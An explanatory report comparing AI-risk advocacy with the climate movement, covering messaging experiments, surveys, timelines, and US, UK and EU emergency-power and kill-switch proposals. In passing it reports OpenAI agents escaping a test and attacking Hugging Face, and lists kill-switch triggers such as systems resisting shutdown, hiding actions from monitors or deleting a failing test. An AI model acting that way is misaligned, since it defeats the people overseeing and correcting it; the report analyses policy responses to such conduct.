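Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. Of the other two, one works for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say they want to mobilize the public. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously and want governments to reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail.

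Trippenbach and colleagues think alarming messages about AI fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no experience of an AI takeover. Millions of people did march against nuclear weapons in 1982, but they reply that nuclear campaigners could draw on Hiroshima and on people's memories of bombed cities. If so, a lack of examples may be a bigger obstacle than fear of death, and a serious AI disaster could provide an example.

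Extinction also came last in a British trial. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. A technology entrepreneur reports the results in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to be relative to the top harm, so 14 would not mean that 14 per cent were willing to act. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

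Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which fits Myles Allen's view that people should be angry about the injustice of climate change. But people who were already keen to act may have been quicker to get angry, so anger may not have caused them to act.

Messages about jobs came first in the American test but well behind messages about the environment in the British one. The American test had no messages about the environment, so we don't know whether they would have beaten jobs there too. Social Change Lab has links to climate campaigning. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and the Climate Emergency Fund is among its donors, according to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. It did register the trial in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

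In an independent online experiment, the economist Abel Brodeur and his co-authors found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulating AI and reduced support for subsidies. The messages had nearly the same effect whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

A message may win signatures for the wrong law. For example, people who are angry about a data centre's electricity use might be satisfied with cheaper bills, which would do nothing to stop superintelligence. Politicians and the public may also respond to different messages. According to the LessWrong post, ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used the risk of extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

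### Concern without action

Social Change Lab uses the term "mobilization gap" for the failure to turn concern about AI into active participation. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. Only 9 per cent mentioned AI, while 58 per cent named climate change, the most common answer, and 42 per cent named nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The question measured what came to mind first, so someone who named three other causes may still think AI is dangerous.

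Two findings from a 2023 American survey do not establish that people believe AI is dangerous without worrying about it. About 22 per cent of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. *Effective AI Outreach*, a guide for campaigners, calls these findings "quite striking when juxtaposed". But the 22 per cent could all have been among the remaining 28 per cent, who worried at least a fair amount.

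More recent surveys measure caution about AI better than they measure belief that it could cause extinction. In June 2026 Deltapoll questioned 2,055 UK adults for King's Digital Future Institute and RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI. People were becoming more cautious about AI, and some limited or rejected its use, but they still saw potential benefits. *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 adults, reports overwhelming support for more active regulation and claims that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote. People can want stricter rules because of scams or job losses without believing that AI could kill everyone.

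The LessWrong post also reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, despite more warnings. If true, this might be a sign of crisis fatigue. The post credits the figures to the Seismic Foundation. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite its research among polls in which such concern held steady at around 60 per cent. The reported fall may come from comparing answers to different questions.

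### Copying the climate movement

Some activists want AI safety to become a mass movement like the climate movement. A Social Change Lab report quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found that most advocacy had been "insider-focused", with experts talking to companies and governments. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, thinks climate campaigners succeeded partly by dividing up the work. Some made ideas like the climate emergency mainstream, while others pressed for particular changes or backed green candidates. She says this worked because they shared one overall goal, to slow and reverse warming. She isn't sure that screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear superintelligence could ever agree on one.

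Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, expects a mass movement to confuse the policy debate with misguided proposals. Others worry that such a movement would make AI safety a partisan issue, as climate change became in the United States. Rogers finds some of the opposition to a mass movement dismissive of the public, but considers the worry about polarization more reasonable.

So far the movement is small. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. The LessWrong post contrasts this with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which got over 1,800 signatures, but signing a petition takes much less time than marching. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, says protests are small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

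A few activists have gone much further. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. In a more worrying case, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat an activist had allegedly made. Stop AI, which the activist reportedly belonged to, and PauseAI both condemned violence. A single alleged threat is very weak evidence of how alarm affects activists in general.

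### What should you give up for an emergency?

People who work on AI risk have told Anna Salamon that they put parts of normal life on hold because AI is an emergency. She helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and is not Margaret Klein Salamon, the psychologist who promotes "emergency mode". Her widely read LessWrong post, *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), argues that the answer depends on two things.

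How much people should sacrifice in an emergency depends partly on how long it will last. Someone with five hours to finish a task may do best to skip sleep, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping normally. Taking on debt, skipping meals and neglecting friends can also help for a while, though how long varies. Anna Salamon thought the most dangerous time for AI might be only a couple of years away or more than thirty. Four years later, Jacob Coxon's former colleagues expect that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but even if they are right, three years is too long to go without rest.

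The other is whether people know what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage has good reason to work overtime at a dull job. Most people who worry about AI have no such clear instructions, so Anna Salamon thinks they should protect their general abilities, including friendships, hobbies and wide reading, because they can't tell which will be useful. She cares more about this argument than the one about time. This argument applies less to someone with a well-defined job, such as an engineer repairing the system from which OpenAI's agents escaped, who might sensibly work late for a week.

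She had seen more burnout than she thought useful, including among people who worked too hard at "random" internships in machine learning. Many people had also told her that they lost serious hobbies or intellectual interests after joining AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These are one person's observations, and people whose lives hadn't changed had less reason to tell her.

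An emergency can also be attractive because it leaves no awkward choices and no doubt about what matters. In a later review, printed below *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, a reader admitted to being "drawn to scenarios where all the moves are forced moves" and had started to notice this attraction even when acting on it wasn't worthwhile. Michael Mann's critics accuse him of comforting people with hope, but alarm can evidently be comforting too.

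In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers as a warning the nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation who didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money. He thinks that their fear may have been reasonable, given how close the world came to nuclear war, but that a small risk of catastrophe is a poor reason to reorganize your life unless you can affect the risk.

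### How common is distress?

Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician who studies psychology, has described survey results for people working on AI safety on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

| Problem | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

About 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and most were under chronic strain but still functioning.

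This survey is weak evidence that emergency thinking causes burnout. People who are struggling may be more likely to respond, and there was no comparison group. Many AI safety jobs are short fellowships, after which people have to compete for the next one. Overwork and insecure contracts could explain why so many find it hard to switch off. Fear of death was the least common problem in the table, but the guilt could also come from a sense of emergency.

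Some people who work on AI suffer because of what they see at work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* warns that red-teaming, in which people pose as malicious users to find out whether a model will produce harmful content, can damage their mental health. An employer could help red-teamers by temporarily moving them to other tasks, but that might do little for a colleague who is anxious about superintelligence.

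## How far is AI risk like climate change?

Whether people who warn about AI can use the climate movement's experience depends on how alike the two problems are. A climate campaigner who began reading about AI in the summer of 2026 found the debates surprisingly familiar and set out five lessons in *Notes from the other existential risk*. Steve Newman, a software engineer, started from AI instead. His 2023 Second Thoughts article, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, argued that AI risk needs the same patient, long-term work as climate change.

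On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who works on climate agreed with many of the parallels in *What AI governance can learn from climate* but saw few "actionable implications" in them. The reader thought they mostly showed how hard it is to act wisely on a fast-moving, uncertain and politically divisive problem. This is a good objection to loose parallels. Knowing that both problems are global, for instance, doesn't tell anyone what to do. A parallel is more useful when it concerns why a climate policy or message succeeded or failed.

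### Less time to learn from mistakes

Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids". Both problems are global and perhaps irreversible. But the greatest risks from climate change are decades or centuries away, while some experts expect catastrophic risks from AI within a few years.

Governments have had time to make mistakes on climate change and try again. They held the first World Climate Conference in 1979, agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and tried a different kind of treaty in Paris in 2015. Newman's "long game" draws on this history. He wants people to found organizations, get to know politicians, win small victories early and gradually persuade the public that AI needs regulation. His model is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, for which climate groups had spent years preparing policies before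 Congress was ready to pass them. (Congress has since repealed much of it, so even a long game can be lost.)

Newman wrote in 2023 that the really serious risks would come "in the middle and long run". If they come in the next two years, most of his programme is too slow. But his proposal to build organizations before anyone knows exactly what they should ask for is sensible on any schedule. He compares this to training for a race before you know the route.

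### A handful of companies, for now

Climate change has billions of emitters, while *Notes from the other existential risk* counts only a handful of leading AI companies and "a dozen or two states that matter". The essay suggests that this might make AI the easier problem. It also quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who expect controls on development to become less feasible as the number of developers grows. AI may therefore become more like climate change.

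Even a few companies can find it hard to cooperate. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* points out that most states are wary of strict regulation because they fear it will drive innovation abroad, and that the climate crisis shows how badly global institutions handle such problems.

Partial cooperation also achieves less with AI than with climate change. If the countries responsible for five-sixths of CO2 emissions stopped emitting, warming from CO2 would slow to about a sixth of its present rate. If ten of the twelve most advanced AI companies stopped, the other two could still build a system that nobody could control. Stopping the ten would delay the danger somewhat, but would not remove five-sixths of it.

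The Effective Altruism Forum post concludes from this, in its author's reply to a reader, that an AI treaty should make leaving expensive, for example by limiting access to markets. The model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out, rather than the Paris Agreement, which countries can leave without penalty.

### What people can undo

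Newman sees no plausible way for climate change to kill everyone, but thinks AI could, and that would be irreversible. Most other harm from AI is easier to reverse than climate change. A council that finds its benefits software is biased can switch it off and pay people what it owes them, whereas CO2 from a power station stays in the air for centuries. A company can also shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

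The lesson that it is never too late therefore applies to much of the harm from AI, but not to extinction or a permanent loss of control.

### What scientists agree on and what they can measure

For years, climate campaigners could say that 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed that people were warming the planet. The nearest equivalent for AI is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, over half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. That was the highest of several results. The survey's abstract gives a range of 38 to 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

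The two kinds of agreement are hard to compare because the 97 per cent agreed about something already happening, while the AI researchers were guessing at the probability of a future disaster. Climate scientists also disagree about possible future disasters, such as the collapse of the Atlantic currents.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary far more than most estimates in climate science. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent, roughly 200 times as high. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that predictions are guesses and that people's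 desires influence them.

Individual estimates can also change suddenly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, lowered his estimate of the probability of extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent in January 2026. By comparison, in 1979 scientists estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and in 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C.

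AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the AI figures, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts, have no validated method behind them. It adds that governments don't spend much on defending against alien invasion just because someone can imagine one. Resources takes the opposite view, relying on the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument that a small chance of climate catastrophe was enough to justify strong policies. Weitzman could at least start from published ranges for how much the world would warm. But the comparison with aliens is too dismissive, because AI systems exist and some have already broken out of their tests. Governments can act on that evidence without settling whether the risk of extinction is 1 per cent or 10.

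Even the existing measurements are hard for outsiders to check. In November 2026, four researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported on 11 weeks spent at Anthropic. They estimated that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could help competitors. Oil companies have no such control over measurements of CO2 in the air, which are public.

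This makes it harder to copy the Montreal Protocol, which worked partly because scientists gave governments specific things to measure. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls for a legal ban on releasing any AI model that passes certain capability tests, but acknowledges that the models improve too fast for the tests to keep up.

### Who gains from carrying on

*Notes from the other existential risk* contends that restraint is much harder to argue for with AI than it ever was with climate, because AI companies promise cures, whereas nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. Fossil fuels are enormously useful too, but the alternatives have become much cheaper. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, by Newman's figures, and cheap ones now appeal even to people who don't care about the climate.

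Newman doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. He may be too pessimistic about faults that customers notice, because few firms would pay for an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. But a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control would still sell, because customers would not notice the fault beforehand.

Newman also thinks AI safety would cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars needed to replace power stations, cars and boilers. That is plausible for research and inspections, but a long pause would cost far more, through lost benefits and investor losses that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

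### Is there enough time to react?

Tim Lenton and his co-authors use the ratio of reaction time (τ) to time left (T), which is above 1 when people need more time than they have. The ratio can also be calculated for dangers other than climate change.

For AI, one estimate of τ comes from the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, 5.3 years later, in August 2026. California gives a shorter estimate. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* notes that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and that the state did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. That took 2.8 years.

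T depends on whose forecast one believes. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace an AI company's programmers, was mid-2028. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in June, the median expert expected AGI in 2050. In November the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

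| Forecast | T from December 2026 | τ / T (EU, 5.3 years) | τ / T (California, 2.8 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 | 1.1 years | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Automated coder in mid-2028 | 1.6 years | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| AGI in 2050 | 23.6 years | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With the European figure, the ratio is about 3 for the automated coder and about 0.2 for AGI in 2050. A law on the European timetable would therefore come years too late for the automated coder, but lawmakers could wait until the 2040s to propose it if AGI arrives in 2050.

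None of these is the date of a catastrophe. An AI that writes all of a company's code hasn't escaped anyone's control, and AGI might never escape it either. Even mass unemployment could come much later than AGI. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will take ten years or more to go from being able to do 90 per cent of office jobs to doing half of them. The experts' median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they considered 80 per cent likely, and uses a demanding definition of AGI.

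The choice of τ is debatable too. The Commission's first draft hardly dealt with general-purpose models, so τ could be measured from the release of ChatGPT, which would make it 3.7 years. Governments can also act quickly when frightened. British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. On the other hand, neither the European nor the Californian law would stop a company from building superintelligence, and nobody knows how long researchers will take to learn to control it.

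The ratio for climate change ranged from 0.6 to 8.7, mainly because people can choose different limits on warming. The ratio for AI varies because forecasters disagree about what will happen, and no government can settle that disagreement by choosing a target.

It may be better to ask how likely AGI is to arrive before a law on AI takes full effect. Alexander puts the chance of AGI at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. A law proposed today would take full effect in early 2032 if it followed the European timetable. Interpolating between his figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance that AGI would come first. Someone who shares his estimates can therefore think lawmakers should start now without expecting AGI by 2027.

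### When forecasts become deadlines

Forecasts of AGI moved in both directions within about a year. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes how a journalist interviewed 20 people who study or campaign on AI safety for MIT Technology Review in the following months. Most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish.

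METR's report on Anthropic then led many people to move their forecasts earlier. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones calls such a short forecast an outlier even among people who fear AI, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting.

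The press soon turned these forecasts into headlines. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on 19 November by the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) wrote that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". The headline omits the AI Futures Project's condition that nobody slows down. If companies do slow down and nothing dramatic happens in 2027, the forecast will not have failed, but many people will probably remember only the year.

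Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that she worried people might stop believing anyone who warns about AI if AGI doesn't arrive by the dates in the most aggressive forecasts. Opponents didn't wait for those dates to pass. After GPT-5's release, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The Spectator and Hot Air had treated climate deadlines in much the same way.

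In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that forecasts of imminent AGI made AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be, because people believed promises that the companies have yet to keep. The companies' sales must explain some of that power too. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a New York Times essay on climate, Covid and AI, describes the risk of sounding like a prophet when extending a rising trend to humanity's possible fate, even if the aim is to prevent that fate.

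The case for preparing doesn't depend on a particular year. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says it "isn't about imminence". Toner thinks many people should be working on AGI if it is possible at any time in the next 30 years. Marcus, who finds forecasts of two or three years absurd, says even 10 to 20 years "is not a lot". Climate scientists who disagreed about when warming would reach 1.5°C could likewise agree that emissions had to fall.

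*Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further in claiming that most changes in the forecasts make no difference to anyone with a good plan. That is true of someone who wants an immediate pause, but less so of a charity that has to choose between funding doctoral students, who will finish in five years, and hiring experienced engineers now. Mowshowitz's advice suits such a charity better. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback for a quiet 2027. *Notes from the other existential risk* similarly recommends preparations that work in every scenario.

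### Is there a cliff?

The same essay calls the climate movement's 1.5°C target "a cliff that wasn't there", and expects no exact point at which AI goes from safe to dangerous either. AGI is certainly a poor candidate for such a point. *Enough about AI timelines* says AGI has more or less arrived, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects it in 2050. These views are 24 years apart, so they must rest on different definitions of AGI.

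Self-improvement is a better candidate for a real threshold, because it could sustain itself, as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet can. Suppose that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement g times as large. The total effect of an improvement of size 1 is then

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

as long as g is less than 1. If g is 0.5, the feedback doubles the original improvement, and if g is 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. Once g reaches 1, the sum has no limit.

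Climate scientists use the same sum. Doubling the CO2 in the air would by itself warm the world by about 1.2°C, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Such feedbacks are strong, with a combined g of about 0.6, and raise the total to about 3°C without causing runaway warming.

METR's report therefore doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold. Progress could be twice as fast and still level off if easy improvements run out or computing power becomes scarce. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI released richer data than Anthropic did and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Alexander calls self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his forecast and thinks it could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

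Newman considers the loss of human control the one real threshold in AI. Below it, each increase in capability brings somewhat more spam, unemployment and crime. Since nobody knows where that threshold lies, he regards any limit, such as a ban on models above a certain size, as arbitrary. Governments found the 2°C limit useful even though it was also arbitrary. But AI has no equivalent of the temperature scale, so nobody can say how much each new model adds to the chance of crossing the threshold.

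### Small gains in the odds

The claim that every fraction of a degree matters has a counterpart in AI risk. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, announced that his institute's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but he meant the argument. He thought AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and that people should still try to improve the odds of survival.

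He proposed measuring their success by the logarithm of the odds of survival, which are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Each doubling of the odds counts as one "bit" of dignity.

| Chance of survival before | After | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
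| 50% | 67% | 17 | 1.0 |

Yudkowsky uses this scale because success may need a lot of progress before the chance of survival visibly rises. Early work hardly changes the percentage, but on a logarithmic scale it counts as much as later work. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, even when one action would clearly help more than another, and that a goal they can make progress towards might keep them working.

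Yudkowsky's phrase "death with dignity" might put people off. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts his goal of improving the odds but finds the phrase "demotivating and depressing". In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win the game for a losing player. Yudkowsky's argument resembles the constructive doubt that was associated with action in the American climate survey, but someone who reads only his title could easily take it for fatalism.

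Counting in bits can also lead to bad choices when people don't know how dangerous AI is. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. One project would raise the chance from 1 per cent to 2 but wouldn't help if it were already 50. Another would raise it from 50 per cent to 60 but wouldn't help if it were only 1. On average, the first project gains 0.5 bits and the second 0.3, so a person who counts bits would choose the first. But the first adds only half a percentage point to the overall chance of survival, while the second adds five.

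## What would emergency powers or wartime mobilization mean for AI?

Bernie Sanders's speech triggered no legal powers, but a president who declared AI a national emergency would gain many. Some of these might help the government stop a dangerous system, while others could help companies build more powerful systems sooner. The National Emergencies Act leaves the choice between them to the president.

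### What a president could do

Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024) counts over 130 special powers that a president can use after declaring a national emergency, such as shutting down communications facilities and drawing on defence stockpiles. Congress wrote most of them long before AI was a concern, so they are poorly suited to it.

The Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch for AI. A speaker at a 2024 Senate hearing said it gives the president "nearly unchallenged authority" to restrict the internet and control computer systems (*Gary Peters Leads Senate Homeland Security Committee Hearing On Emergency Powers*, Dailymotion). This slightly overstates the power, because the Act's provisions on wired networks apply only during a war or the threat of one. A president would also have to persuade a court that a data centre is a communications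 facility.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings with foreigners. But ABC News' *The 911 presidency* explains that the law requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. It would therefore apply more easily to a Chinese model than to an American one that had escaped from its developer.

Presidents can also act on AI without declaring an emergency. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to test their models and report the results. The Mercatus Center, a critic of the order, notes that it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant for national defence. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, his Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

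Taking over an AI company would be much harder. *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 New Republic article, argued that the president should declare an emergency and take "just enough control" of companies like OpenAI, starting with government-paid directors on their boards. It based the authority for this mainly on the president's war powers. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without permission from Congress. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) likewise stresses that a president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress and do not override constitutional rights.

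Goitein also shows why the law may not be enough. Earlier presidents mostly used these powers with restraint, but in 2019 Trump became the first to declare a national emergency under the 1976 Act expressly to get around Congress. By June 2025, 30 of his 150 executive orders had cited emergency powers, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News.

### What a governor could do

American governors also have emergency powers, under state laws that legislators wrote for floods, fires and enemy attacks. In October 2026 Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute warned that many of these laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many also let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict people's movement and commandeer private property. A governor alarmed about AI could therefore use such a law to take over a data centre.

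Frazier accepts that a governor might one day need to respond to a danger from AI. He had just attended a conference where employees of AI companies speculated about swarms of agents taking hospitals offline. But he wants legislators to limit emergency powers before that happens, because of what happened during COVID-19. Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that allowed emergencies to be extended indefinitely, until the state's Supreme Court struck it down. Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and Kentucky and Ohio passed limits too. These changes came after governors had used their powers and the argument had become partisan.

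Frazier's proposals for AI are quite specific:

- **Trigger.** A governor would need objective findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved that AI had disrupted the power grid. Public anxiety or a company's internal warning would not be enough.
- **Approval.** A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- **Duration and scope.** Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the powers that apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

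None of this would stop a governor from acting in the first few hours.

### The case for an off switch

Other people worry more that no official could act in time. A student who interviewed AI safety researchers argues in The Progressive that the government needs legal authority, set up in advance, to shut down a dangerous system "the moment a crisis begins". California makes AI companies report serious incidents within 15 days, but the student complains that no public body can then do anything about them. The student also asks for legislation "on the shelf, ready to pass". That would be a weaker safeguard, since Congress would still have to vote during the crisis.

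Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a standing power in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would apply to AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if their operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down. After certain incidents, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to take action proportionate to the danger. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

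The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue might decide to pay, since the fine would be only about a seventh of its daily revenue.

An order could follow if a system

- resisted a lawful instruction to shut down
- hid what it was doing from its monitors
- unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage
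- pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The first three are fairly objective. The last could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, which is a nuisance rather than an emergency. The secretary alone would decide whether an incident had happened, after consulting two other officials.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, using a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the attack its supporters cite. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time for an emergency power. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before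 the new Congress meets in January.

### Would a switch work?

The printed text of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. That timing doesn't support the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better objection in the same article. He thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly against an intrusion, and that companies might do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

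An executive at a data software company argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that large organizations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. The executive recommends tracking which passwords and networks each agent can reach and revoking them one at a time. This is sensible advice for ordinary incidents, but it works only if the operator still has control. The bill also allows for milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving a hospital to an earlier version, but no switch can recall a model that someone has already downloaded.

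### Britain and the European Union

Britain has debated almost the same power. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), backed by 11 other MPs from three parties and one independent. It would let a minister, as a last resort, shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it if AI had contributed to a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to practise regularly for a shutdown, and could not restart until they had reported what went wrong and taken steps to prevent a repeat.

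In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a similar amendment in the House of Lords. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), the government rejected the idea on 11 September because Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and other countries could still develop or misuse the models. The objection holds for a model running in Virginia, but it is a weak reason not to have a switch for data centres in Britain.

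A month later the government tabled an amendment of its own. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it. Her complaint illustrates that governments can also rush ordinary legislation. She also fears that regulation will delay British access to foreign models, which the country needs to defend itself against cyberattacks.

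UK ministers may already have more power than either side mentions. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations in an emergency, including regulations to requisition property. These lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. Nobody has tested whether these powers would cover a data centre, and the government chose not to use the Act even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

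The EU relies on ordinary regulation. According to TechRadar, Article 55 of the AI Act has no "red button", but requires developers of the riskiest models to assess risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. Article 93 also allows the European Commission to have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and developers who refuse can be fined. This process is slower than a kill switch but doesn't require an emergency.

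### Where the two sides agree

Frazier and the supporters of an off switch agree that legislators should write the rules for emergency powers before a crisis, and that officials should be able to use those powers only after a specific trigger. They differ more over how the powers end.

| | Frazier | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence | could be an independent technical body | the homeland security secretary | a minister with "reasonable grounds" |
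| Role of the legislature | must approve, for example within 14 days | receives a report | receives a report within seven days, then debates it if possible |
| End date | fixed, with a vote on each renewal | none | none, but a review before restarting |

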